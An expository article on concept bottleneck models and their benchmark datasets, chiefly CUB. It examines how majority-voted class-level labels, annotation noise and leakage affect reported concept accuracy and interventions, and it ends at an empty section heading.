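# Benchmark Datasets for Concept Bottleneck Models and Their Annotation Artifacts

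## Concept bottleneck models and the labelled data they need

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a set of human-readable properties of the input, called concepts, and then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. For a bird photograph, the concepts might be "has a black wing" and "has a hooked bill", and the label is the species. For a knee X-ray, they might be "bone spur" and "narrowed joint space", and the label is a grade of arthritis. An ordinary neural network goes straight from the pixels to the label, so a person who doubts its answer has little to inspect. With a CBM, a radiologist should be able to see which findings produced the grade, correct a wrong one, and check whether the grade changes.

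In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trace the idea behind concept bottleneck models (CBMs) to systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals, which end-to-end neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the idea with a method for turning almost any modern network into a CBM. They resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a training penalty when those units disagree with the concept labels. This method needs concept labels for every training example, and few datasets have them. Most of the evidence about CBMs therefore comes from a handful of labelled datasets and is limited by the quality of their labels.

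### From a photograph to a species

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor g is an image network that turns the input x into concept scores g(x), each between 0 and 1. The label predictor f, often a single layer of weights, turns those scores into the prediction f(g(x)). The bottleneck is the requirement that x can affect the prediction only through g(x). For example, given a photograph of a big black bird, the concept predictor might output 0.97 for "black wing", 0.94 for "black bill" and 0.30 for "large". From these scores the label predictor computes how likely each species is, and "crow" comes out ahead of "raven". If an ornithologist sees that the bird is large and changes 0.30 to 1, the label predictor runs again and the answer becomes "raven".

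Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the concept predictor and the label predictor. In independent training, the concept predictor learns from images and their concept labels, while the label predictor learns separately from the true concept labels and the species. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its predicted scores, errors included. In joint training, both learn together by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. When λ is small, the predicted concepts can depart from the concept labels if that improves species prediction, and at λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence. On bird photographs, the species error was 19.9% for joint training, 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

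*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the concept embedding model (CEM), a variant designed to close that gap. For each concept, a CEM computes a score p and two vectors (lists of numbers), one for "present" and one for "absent". The label predictor receives the mixture p × present + (1 − p) × absent. If the model gives "black wing" a score of 0.1 but a person knows the wing is black, the person can set p to 1, and the label predictor then receives only the "present" vector. Training randomly replaces some predicted scores with true concept values so that the model learns to respond to such corrections. Because the vectors vary from photograph to photograph, they can carry far more information than the single score a user sees.

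### Accuracies, corrections and leakage

Task accuracy is how often the final label is right. A model that names the correct species for 160 of 200 test photographs has a task accuracy of 80%. Concept accuracy is the share of concept predictions that match the dataset's concept labels. With 112 concepts per photograph, the same 200 photographs require 22,400 concept predictions, and a model that matches the labels on 21,728 of them has a concept accuracy of 97%, which is about what Koh and colleagues reported for birds. (For knee X-rays, where the grade is a number from 0 to 3, they measured the size of the error instead.)

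Concept accuracy can be misleading because only about one in ten of the bird concept labels is "present", so a predictor that always answered "absent" would score around 90%. The measure also compares predictions only with the labels, not with the photograph, so a model gains credit for reproducing an annotator's mistake and loses credit for detecting something the annotator missed.

An intervention replaces one or more predicted concepts with supposedly true values at test time and recomputes the final label, as the ornithologist did with the raven. Researchers usually report the gain in task accuracy. If the model classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly before the corrections and 88 afterwards, the gain is 8 percentage points. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter comparison with an ordinary network that has no concepts. If that network already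 gets 85 right, the human corrections give an advantage of only 3 points over it.

Koh and colleagues simulated the expert with an oracle instead of recruiting radiologists or birders. The oracle returns the "true" value of any concept on request, which in practice is the dataset's own label, so any error in the labels enters the experiment as a correction. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species share the same concept values.

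Leakage occurs when the label predictor receives information about the final label that the named concepts do not express, either through the concept scores or by another route. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built an extreme case from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and every 5, trained a concept predictor on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a label predictor to tell odd from even digits using only those two scores. Both concepts were false for every image, so the label predictor should have done no better than chance, but it reached 69% accuracy. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for that concept, and that distance varies systematically between digits. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept predictor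 before it had any contact with the odd-or-even task, so sequential training does not prevent leakage.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage about the task occurs when a concept's learned representation has more mutual information with the final label than the concept's true value has. Leakage between concepts is the same excess, measured against another concept instead of the label. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not record, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the "tumour grade" score. A clinician who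 corrects the grade then also alters the information about spread, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign whenever the concept list lacks something the task needs, such as "scales" for recognising reptiles. A strictly leak-free model would then be inaccurate, and its concepts would not fully explain the label. The paper also argues that a leaky model can still respond well to corrections if its training also minimises the task loss with every concept set to its true value. Defenders and critics of leakage agree on the mechanism but disagree about how much a user loses when part of the model's reasoning is hidden. The question is pressing for CEMs because *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues,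 2026) found that the concept scores a CEM displays are not enough to reconstruct its species predictions.

Measuring leakage also requires concept labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a test that trains one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted concepts, and counts any advantage of the second as leakage. If the labels contain many errors, a concept predictor that identifies wing colour more accurately than the annotator did will appear to leak.

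### What an ideal dataset would supply

These definitions all depend on a "true" concept value, so the data first needs concept labels that are true of each individual input. If a photograph shows only a bird's head, the label "red legs" may be correct for the species, but the photograph doesn't support it. A model can learn to predict the label only from other cues, such as the shape of the head.

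The final label must also depend on the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's formal condition is that the input should add almost no information about the label once the concepts are known. Knee X-rays come fairly close to meeting this condition because radiologists use findings such as joint space narrowing directly when they assign the arthritis grade.

The last requirement is that people have a reason to correct concepts. Koh and colleagues name two situations where they do. Concepts may be easier to identify than the final label, as a bird's wing colour is easier to identify than its exact species, or the profession may define the label by a standard set of findings, as medicine often does. Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, is a good case because clinicians already look for dots and streaks in a lesion and hesitate to use a model whose reasoning they cannot check. Predicting whether a face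 is attractive from its features is a poor case because correcting "smiling" doesn't help anyone make a better decision.

### Labels for each image or for each class

Concept labels can be per-image or class-level. Per-image labels (also called "instance-level") record the concepts separately for each image, while class-level labels are identical for every image of the same class. The knee X-rays have per-image labels, so two knees with the same grade can differ in their findings. CUB, the bird dataset used in most CBM research, originally had per-image labels from crowdworkers, but Koh and colleagues converted them to class-level labels by majority voting. For example, if annotators marked "black wing" in 36 of a species' 60 photographs, majority voting sets the concept to "present" for all 60, which changes the label of the other 24.

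Each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and voting removes random mistakes. It also removes real differences, such as those between males and females or between front and rear views of a bird. Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's two sets of labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rose to at most about 84% when they kept only the labels that annotators were most certain about, so annotators' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch.

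Whether CUB's concepts are sufficient for the task also depends on whether the labels are class-level or per-image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat the 112 concepts as a complete description of the species, which fits class-level labels. Each species then has its own fixed list of concepts, so the list identifies the species. A model that recognises the species can also fill in all 112 concepts without detecting them in the image. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB concept-incomplete, which fits per-image labels. With those labels, the best classifier they trained on the true concept values named the species correctly only 37.5% of the time. They do not treat that figure as an upper limit on accuracy, because the labels are noisy and an image can show gradations that a yes-or-no label drops.

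Class-level labels are still used. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports experiments on the 112 class-level bird concepts and on a set of animal photographs that also assigns the same attributes to every image of a species.

### The datasets that researchers use

Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and counted the datasets behind them. CUB appears in 72, well over half. The counts add up to more than 123 because many papers use several datasets. The survey also marks four faults: noisy labels, meaning annotator errors or uncertainty; missing labels, meaning values that nobody recorded; subjective concepts; and the lack of a clear use, meaning that correcting a concept has no practical stake. For the seven most used datasets the survey gives these figures:

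| Dataset | Final label | Inputs | Concepts | Papers | Faults marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |
| AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) | animal species | 37,322 | 85 | 22 | noisy, missing, no clear use |
| CelebA | facial attributes | 202,599 | 40 | 21 | noisy, subjective, no clear use |
| SkinCon | type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | noisy, subjective |
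| Derm7pt | melanoma or not | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | subjective |
| CheXpert | chest abnormalities | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | noisy, missing, subjective |
| OAI (Osteoarthritis Initiative) | severity of knee arthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | missing; noise not checkable |

CUB is the only one of the seven datasets with all four marks. Derm7pt and OAI, which have the fewest, appear in at most 16 papers combined. Each mark shows that a fault exists but not how large it is. Some marks are also debatable. For example, AwA2 has no mark for subjectivity, yet its attributes come from a table of how strongly people associate 85 properties with 50 kinds of animal.

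Researchers rely on so few datasets largely because annotation is expensive. A dataset with m concepts needs roughly m times the annotation of one with a single label, and for CUB that means about 3.7 million yes-or-no labels on top of 11,788 species labels. Koh and colleagues point out that concept labels may add little work when a doctor must examine each image anyway, and that good concepts can reduce the training data needed. On the knee X-rays, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. Some researchers have language models write the concepts and labels, which introduces errors that are hard to measure. Skirzyński and colleagues instead generate artificial images whose concepts they know exactly.

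Most research has instead borrowed labels from datasets made for other purposes. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, made CUB for computer-vision research on telling very similar categories apart and locating the parts of an object. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, made the first Animals with Attributes to test whether a system can recognise an animal from a description without training images of it, which requires one description per species. Wah and colleagues also cautioned that attribute labels suffer more from annotation error and subjectivity than species labels do, nine years before Koh and colleagues trained a CBM on CUB.

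## The CUB birds dataset: from crowdsourced answers to one label per species

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 photographs for most species. Wah and colleagues extended an earlier dataset of 200 bird species by roughly doubling the number of photographs and adding the positions of body parts. Online workers answered questions about single photographs, and most CBM research uses class-level concept labels derived from those answers.

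### Collecting the photographs and the answers

Wah and colleagues took the species names from an online field guide and gathered the images through Flickr's search. They then showed each image to several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and used the responses to filter the collection. They mention no check by a bird expert. They also note that many sparrows look nearly the same even to expert birdwatchers, and 21 of CUB's 200 species are sparrows, so some photographs probably have the wrong species name. Majority voting makes this error worse, because the photograph then gets every concept label of the wrong species.

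The images also overlap with ImageNet, a large photo collection used to pretrain many image networks. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns on the dataset's page that a network pretrained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of CUB's test photographs. Koh and colleagues started from such a network. The overlap could raise task accuracy on CUB, but it doesn't affect whether the concept labels are correct.

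Wah and colleagues call the properties in CUB attributes, and a CBM's concepts are the attributes that remain after processing. The vocabulary comes from an online bird identification tool with 28 questions, on properties such as belly colour, bill shape and size, and 312 possible answers. Sixteen of the questions ask about colour and account for 239 of the answers. Belly colour alone has 15, including blue, brown, rufous (reddish-brown) and buff. Workers filled in an online form with these questions for every photograph, answering about 330,000 questions in total. The dataset stores each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no attribute, so "brown belly" and "buff belly" are two attributes.

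Some of these questions are easier to answer after watching a live bird than from a photograph. For instance, the size question offers five ranges in inches, but a photograph of a bird against the sky gives no scale.

According to the file description that Wah and colleagues distribute with the data, each record holds the worker's judgement (present or absent), a certainty score and the time spent in seconds. The certainty score runs from 1, for a part that is not visible, to 4, for a definite answer. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) used the times to estimate how long a person takes to correct a concept in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*.

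Five workers marked the positions of 15 body parts, such as the beak, in each photograph. The official position of each part is the median of their clicks, so the other four workers outweigh one worker's mistake. Only one worker labelled each photograph's attributes, so nobody can check a doubtful bill colour against a second opinion on that photograph. The only other opinions concern different photographs of the same species, and Koh and colleagues used those.

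### From 312 attributes to 112 concepts

Some answers on the form overlap. Koh and colleagues give the example of a species whose belly some workers call red and others call rufous. To reduce this noise, they applied majority voting, marking an attribute as present for a species only if more than 50% of its photographs have it.

They then removed the rare attributes, keeping only those present in at least 10 species after the vote. This cut 200 attributes and left 112. The result is in effect a table with 200 rows and 112 columns, and each photograph's concept labels are the row for its species.

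CUB already came with a similar table that preserves more information. For each species, it gives the percentage of the time that people judged each of the 312 attributes present. It therefore shows the difference between an attribute with 58% support and one with 100% support, which is lost when the vote marks both as "present".

Koh and colleagues leave two details of the vote unclear. They write that birds of one species "in the training data" share the same labels, which suggests that only training photographs count, but they don't say so explicitly. They also don't explain whether an "absent" answer with the certainty score for "not visible" counts as a vote against the attribute or is left out. They do state that they don't use the visibility information in training, so the model is penalized for missing "grey legs" even when the bird's legs are under water.

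The ten-species filter also limited the colours that the concepts can record. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, part of a software library for concept-based models, lists the remaining attributes. Each of the 28 questions keeps at least one answer. "Black" remains an answer to all sixteen colour questions and "brown" to twelve. No attribute for red, rufous, orange, green, olive, pink, purple or iridescent remains for any part of the body, and blue remains only for the forehead and the crown. CUB includes the cardinal, the scarlet tanager, the vermilion flycatcher and the green jay, but none of the 112 concepts records the red or green that most people would mention first.

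Red birds are fairly rare in CUB, which may be enough to explain why few species are labelled red. Overlapping colour words may also have contributed. If 25 workers call a species' belly red, 20 call it rufous and 15 call it orange, no colour passes 50%. The species then gets no belly colour, although all 60 workers saw roughly the same thing.

The filter removed the size labels "large" (16 to 32 inches) and "very large" (32 to 72 inches), so each won a majority in fewer than ten species. Yet CUB contains the mallard, the gadwall, the common raven, the red-breasted merganser, the Pacific loon, the western grebe and eight kinds of gull, and nearly all of these birds are 16 to 32 inches long. The workers probably underestimated the size of birds in photographs without a scale, or split their answers between neighbouring ranges. Pooling answers corrects a mistake only if most workers avoid it.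 If the photographs mislead many of them, the wrong answer can win the vote or keep any answer from reaching a majority. The ornithologist who corrected "large" to turn a crow into a raven could not have done so with these 112 concepts.

### A species whose males and females differ

Koh and colleagues consider it mostly true that all birds of a CUB species share the same concepts, with exceptions for hidden body parts, differences between the sexes and differences between ages. Males and females look different in both the mallard and the red-breasted merganser, which are CUB species. *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (2020) describes a system that finds similar photographs by their attributes. Given a male mallard, the system returned male mergansers, and given a female mallard, it returned females. The attributes of a single photograph can therefore carry information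 about the bird's sex, which is lost when the whole species gets the same label.

An example with invented counts shows how the vote affects such a species. Suppose there are 60 photographs, 35 of males, which have a black crown, and 25 of females, which have a brown one. Both sexes have a yellow belly and grey legs, but tall grass hides the legs in 12 photographs of males and 8 of females. Suppose also that the workers make no mistakes, that they answer "absent" for legs they cannot see, and that all 60 answers count.

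| Concept | Males showing it | Females showing it | Share of photographs | Label for all 60 | Photographs with a false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black crown | 35 | 0 | 58% | present | 25 (all females) |
| Brown crown | 0 | 25 | 42% | absent | 25 (all females) |
| Yellow belly | 35 | 25 | 100% | present | 0 |
| Grey legs | 23 | 17 | 67% | present | 20 (legs hidden) |

Of the 240 labels, 70 (29%) are false for their photographs. The 23 males with visible legs have no false labels, while the 8 females with hidden legs each have three false labels out of four. "Grey legs" is true of these birds and is false only when the photograph doesn't show the legs, but "black crown" is false of the females themselves. Shin and colleagues argue that voting improves performance because the original labels are noisy, but that it can harm fairness.

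The two details that Koh and colleagues leave open could change this outcome. Suppose first that only the training photographs count toward the majority vote, and that the training set is a random half of the 60 photographs. On average, 17.5 of these 30 photographs show males, but the number varies by chance. In about 6% of random splits, females outnumber males, so the species gets the label "brown crown" and all 35 males get the false labels. In another 9%, there are 15 of each, so neither crown colour exceeds 50% and the species gets no crown colour label.

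Suppose next that the legs are hidden in 35 of the 60 photographs, as they might be for a bird that usually appears on water. If "not visible" answers count as votes against, grey legs get 25 votes out of 60 and every photograph is labelled "absent", which is wrong for the 25 that clearly show grey legs. If those answers are dropped, grey legs get 25 votes out of 25 and every photograph is labelled "present", including the 35 where nobody could confirm it by looking. Neither way of counting matches all the photographs, because no single label is right for all 60.

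### How far the two sets of labels agree

CUB still contains the original answers, so researchers can measure how often this happens in the real dataset. Saralajew and colleagues got their figure of about 82% agreement by comparing those answers with the voted labels on about 1.3 million image–concept pairs. For an average photograph, about 20 of the 112 labels therefore contradict the one person who answered questions about it.

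In 64 to 65% of the conflicts between a worker's answer and the species label, the worker marked the attribute present and the vote made it absent. In the rest, the vote made an attribute present that the worker had not marked. In an average photograph, the vote removes about 13 attributes that the worker marked and adds about 7 that the worker did not. Agreement is measured only on the 112 concepts that passed the ten-species filter, so it excludes discarded answers such as those of workers who correctly marked a cardinal as red.

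Saralajew and colleagues attribute the conflicts to limited observability, aggregation and annotation noise. Limited observability means that the pose, an obstacle or low resolution hides a feature typical of the species. In one of their examples, the species labels include a leg colour and a size that the photograph does not show. Aggregation means that the vote removes real differences within a species, such as the females' brown crown. Annotation noise is worker error. In another example, a worker marked attributes of the body and tail although only the bird's head is visible.

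Agreement is also lower for attributes that are hard to make out, such as those of the tail or fine details of shape, than for overall colour and size. The groups with low agreement are largely the ones that workers often marked as not visible. Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that poor visibility is a main cause of the noise.

Their own test with the certainty scores complicates that conclusion, because agreement never rose above about 84%. Requiring a score of at least 2 already removes every "not visible" answer, and requiring a 4 leaves about 55% of the pairs. If most of the conflicts came from parts that workers recognised as hidden, removing those answers should have raised agreement more. Visibility may still matter, because workers may have answered "absent" with full confidence about parts they could not see, or the difficult parts may be in the picture but too small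 or blurred to judge.

### What an agreement of 82% can mean

Koh and colleagues' reason for voting suggests a favourable reading of the 18% conflict figure. On this view, the birds of a species are nearly alike, the majority is nearly always right, and a conflict is usually a worker's mistake that the vote corrects. The figure then measures how careless or uncertain the workers were, and the voted labels are better than the originals.

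Saralajew and colleagues favour a different reading, in which much of the conflict comes from what each photograph shows. The voted labels would then mark some attributes as present that a photograph doesn't show, and others as absent that it does. A model that described each photograph correctly would match the voted labels only about 82% of the time, which affects how to interpret the much higher concept accuracies that researchers report. The favourable reading, that workers answered carelessly, sets no such limit, because a careful model could agree with the corrected labels more often than those workers did.

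The agreement figure doesn't show whether workers' answers differ from the majority because of mistakes or because birds of the same species look different across images. If all birds of a species were identical and fully visible, and workers got 18% of their answers wrong at random, agreement would be 82% as long as the vote always recovered the truth. Agreement would also be 82% if workers never made a mistake, but 18% of their answers differed from the majority because the birds or their poses differed. Voting would correct the labels in the first case and introduce all the errors in the second.

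The direction of the conflicts also doesn't show whether the worker or the vote was right. An attribute that a worker marked and the vote erased may have been a real feature of a minority of the birds, or it may have been a slip. Most attributes are absent from any given species, so a worker who ticks boxes at random will mostly tick attributes that the species lacks, and the vote will rightly erase them. Split votes between words such as "buff" and "white" also mostly erase attributes. A difference between the sexes, like the one in the crown example, produces erased and added labels in equal numbers, and hidden parts produce mainly added ones. These two causes therefore don't explain why CUB has more erased attributes than added ones, but either careless ticking or real variation spread over several colours could.

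The certainty filter is slightly better evidence. It rules out acknowledged guesses as the main cause of the conflicts, but not confident mistakes. A person who cannot tell rufous from brown, or who misjudges a gull's size, will make those mistakes with a certainty score of 4. The size labels also show why agreement should not be treated as truth. Saralajew and colleagues place size among the attributes that are easy to see and on which the two sets of labels agree comparatively well, yet "large" won a majority in fewer than ten species.

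*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports that CUB's voted labels mark some concepts that are not visible in the picture. In its user study, participants saw a model's concept predictions next to the photographs. The researchers kept only test photographs that showed every relevant part of the bird, and excluded birds facing away from the camera. They also left out concepts such as the main colour of the body because people might judge them differently. These choices address hidden parts and disputed colour words, the two problems a person can spot by looking at the picture, but the remaining photographs may still have incorrect labels.

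A second, independent answer about the same photograph would distinguish between the two explanations. Two careless workers who each err on 18% of answers would agree only about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²), while two perfect workers would always agree, even if the birds varied. CUB originally collected five independent clicks for the position of each beak but only one answer about its colour, so this comparison required new labels, such as those in *CUB-S*, which covers part of the test set.

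## The CUB birds dataset: what high concept accuracy shows

CBMs trained on CUB's class-level labels usually match about 95 to 97% of them. Koh and colleagues took their models' low concept error as a sign that the learned concepts align with the true ones, so that correcting them should work. But a model could reach this accuracy either by finding the wing and detecting that it is black, or by recognising the species and using the 112 labels it has learned for that species.

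### Looking up the species' labels

Saralajew and colleagues point out that, with class-level labels, a model that identifies the species correctly can reach 100% concept accuracy without examining any part of the bird. It only needs to look up the species in a table that lists 112 labels for each one.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) uses playing cards to show when a model can predict concepts from the class alone. If each class is a single card, every image of the two of hearts has the concepts "two" and "hearts", so a model that recognises the class can infer both. If the classes are poker hands, many sets of cards make a straight flush, so a model that recognises the hand must still identify the individual cards. CUB resembles the single-card case because its class-level labels give every image of a species the same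 concepts.

Koh and colleagues' results show how an ordinary species classifier could match a concept bottleneck model's concept accuracy by using a table of each species' concept labels. Their independently trained model named the wrong species for 24.0% of the test photographs and got 3.4% of the concept labels wrong. An ordinary classifier with the same species error rate and the table would make no concept errors on the photographs it classified correctly. On the others, it would output the wrong species' row and err wherever that row differed from the correct one. If the two rows differed on 16 of the 112 concepts on average, its concept error would be 0.24 × 16/112, or 3.4%. For the jointly trained model, with 19.9% species errors and 3.1% concept errors, the rows would have to differ on about 17 concepts.

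Two species that a classifier confuses could plausibly differ in sixteen concepts. For its user study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* used six concepts that separate two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow, after dropping the more subjective ones. The six include "yellow breast" for the first bird and "striped breast" for the second, so the rows for these two species differ in at least six places. The share of labels that are "present" gives an upper limit for species in general.

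### The score for always answering "absent"

Always answering "absent" would score around 90% if, as Koh and colleagues report, there is about one present label for every nine absent ones. That ratio fits the original 312 attributes, because a worker who picks one answer to each of the 28 questions marks 9% of them as present. The ratio is too low for the 112 concepts, which exclude the rare attributes and so are present more often.

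The true share is probably about 20%. Espinosa Zarlenga describes the 112 concepts as 28 groups of mutually exclusive answers. At most 28 can then be present, so always answering "absent" scores at least 75%. Koh and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.92, a measure that rewards finding the present labels and penalises false alarms. With 3.4% errors, an F1 of 0.92 requires about 21% of the labels to be present. If only 10% were present, the same error rate would give an F1 of about 0.83. (The calculation is approximate if they averaged F1 over concepts.)

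In a more direct check, *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested a CBM with a separate network for each concept on generated bird images in which one attribute had changed. The model detected the new attribute in 0.39% of cases and never marked the old one as present, so it predicted "absent" almost every time. It scored 79.4% on CUB's test photographs.

A predictor that ignores the photograph scores about 80% on the class-level labels, so a concept accuracy of 97% is a gain of about 17 points. On the per-image labels, the same predictor scores only about 75%, because workers marked about six more attributes per photograph than the majority vote kept.

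The 20% share also limits how much two species differ on average. If a concept is present in a share p of the species, the chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen species has it is about 2p(1 − p), or 0.32 when p is 0.2. Over 112 concepts, that makes about 36 differences, or fewer if some concepts are more common than others. A classifier that looks up each predicted species' concepts in a table and gets the species wrong 24% of the time would match about 92% of the labels even if it confused species at random. Real confusions are mostly between look-alikes, so 97% is plausible.

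### Species classifiers without concept training

The table also changes how to interpret a comparison by Koh and colleagues. They trained an ordinary network only on species, then fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover each concept from the network's internal features. The probes got 9.3% of the labels wrong, against 3.4% for the CBM, and Koh and colleagues concluded that it helps to train on concepts directly. But the ordinary network named the right species 82.5% of the time, so looking up its predicted species in the table would get at most 6% of the labels wrong, and 2.5% if confused species differ on 16 concepts. The CBM's advantage over the probes is therefore no evidence that concept training taught it to find wings and bills.

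*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports a more extreme experiment with VLG-CBM, a CBM in which software marks each concept as present only on images of particular classes. When the researchers replaced the concepts with random words, the model still roughly matched an ordinary network's species accuracy on CUB, using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. Learning a concept that is positive for only one class is nearly the same task as learning the class. When the software instead checked every concept against every image, accuracy fell substantially for both random words and real concepts, with real concepts doing only slightly better.

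Each of Koh and colleagues' concepts belongs to at least ten species, so no single concept identifies a species, but a species' full list of concepts does. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) trained a concept predictor to 94.9% concept accuracy and then learned one yes-or-no list of concepts for each species. Assigning each photograph to the species whose list was closest to the predicted concepts gave 76.0% task accuracy, compared with 76.5% for a standard label predictor that weighs each concept.

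These results show that a lookup would be enough to produce the published numbers. The pattern of errors in CBMs is partial evidence of whether they actually use one. A system that only used the table would always output some species' exact row. Saralajew and colleagues rounded a CEM's concept scores to yes or no and found that they differed from the nearest row on 3.9 of 112 concepts on average, so the CEM does not copy rows exactly. Its outputs are still much closer to a row than workers' answers, which differ from the row for the bird's species on about 20 concepts. But if most of those 20 are careless answers, a model that examined each bird properly would also produce outputs close to that row.

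### Testing models on both sets of labels

Saralajew and colleagues trained CEMs and joint CBMs separately on the class-level labels and on the workers' original per-image labels, using the same 112 concepts and the same type of image network. They scored every model against both sets. For reference, the table also gives the scores for always answering "absent" and for a perfect species classifier that looks up each species' class-level labels. On the per-image labels, the classifier's score equals the 82% agreement between the two sets.

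| Predictor | Match with class-level labels | Match with per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| CEM trained on class-level labels | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| CBM trained on class-level labels | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| CEM trained on per-image labels | 84.1% | 79.8% |
| CBM trained on per-image labels | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Always "absent" | about 80% | about 75% |
| Correct species plus table | 100% | about 82% |

Concept accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80% when the researchers trained and tested models on per-image labels. Most of the remaining accuracy comes from the labels being mostly "absent". A measure that ignores this imbalance fell further, from about 90% to 67% for the CEM and 64% for the CBM. It gives the probability that a model scores a photograph labelled with a concept above one labelled without it, so 50% is chance.

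When tested on the per-image labels, the models trained on class-level labels did slightly better than those trained on per-image labels, and came within a point of the perfect species classifier with its table. So training on descriptions of individual birds gave these networks no measurable advantage in describing individual birds. Workers' labels may differ from the species' row mostly because of random mistakes, which no model can predict. Or the differences may be real, but the networks could not learn them from about 24 training photographs per species.

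The models trained on per-image labels also matched the class-level labels (84%) better than the labels they had learned from (80%). Their training averaged over many workers' answers, much as the vote did. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the two sets of labels are substantially consistent, but the 84% match is weak support for this because always answering "absent" already scores about 80% on the class-level labels.

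### Naming species from the true concept labels

Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the true concept values predict species by giving classifiers the workers' per-image labels and no image. They left out the class-level labels because any classifier could learn the table matching those labels to species. They tried logistic regression, a neural network with two layers of 256 units, and boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, with 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing. CBMs and CEMs commonly exceed 70%, so they infer that the labelled concepts alone do not explain the models' accuracy.

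However, the workers' mistakes lower the 37.5% figure. If two sparrow species differ on three concepts and workers answer each one wrongly 18% of the time, a classifier that follows the majority of the three answers picks the right species 91% of the time, even if all three features are clearly visible in every photograph. These errors add up when there are many similar species. An image model that detects the three features correctly does not make these mistakes.

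When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the answers with the highest certainty score, accuracy fell to about 25%, because the filter removed useful answers along with doubtful ones. The classifiers also received no information that a worker had called a bird red, because none of the 112 attributes records this.

Yes-or-no labels also omit differences of degree. A concept score of 0.6 for "brown crown" on one bird and 0.9 on another may reflect a real difference in colour, which a label predictor may legitimately use. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the middle of a range without exact limits. Accuracy far above it is a reason to examine the model more closely, but it does not prove that the model ignores its concepts.

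### What the concept scores contain

Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a new linear classifier that received only its concept scores. They repeated this with the scores rounded to yes or no, which removes differences in degree. If the model predicts species more accurately than the new classifier, it probably uses information beyond those scores.

| Model and training labels | Model's own species accuracy | From its concept scores | From rounded scores |
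|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

The accuracy lost when a classifier uses only the CEM's concept scores can be recovered from the model's internal vectors. A classifier fitted to those vectors reached 75.0% with class-level labels and 68.6% with per-image labels, close to the model's own figures, so the fitting method does not explain the lower accuracy of the score-based classifiers. The CBM's smaller gap is harder to interpret because its label predictor was trained together with the image network and the new classifier was not.

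With class-level labels, rounding concept scores to yes or no barely reduced species accuracy. A list of 112 yes-or-no answers alone can identify one of 200 species, so rounding does not remove the species information. Researchers often round the scores to stop leakage, reasoning that a single yes or no cannot carry hidden detail.

With per-image labels, rounding reduced the CEM's accuracy to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% of classifiers given the workers' own answers. The rest of its species information was in the gradations of the scores and in the vectors. The CBM kept 52.1% after rounding, and shades of colour cannot explain its higher accuracy because rounding had removed them. Its concept predictions may have been more consistent than the workers' answers, or they may have tracked the species directly.

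### Restricting the model to small patches

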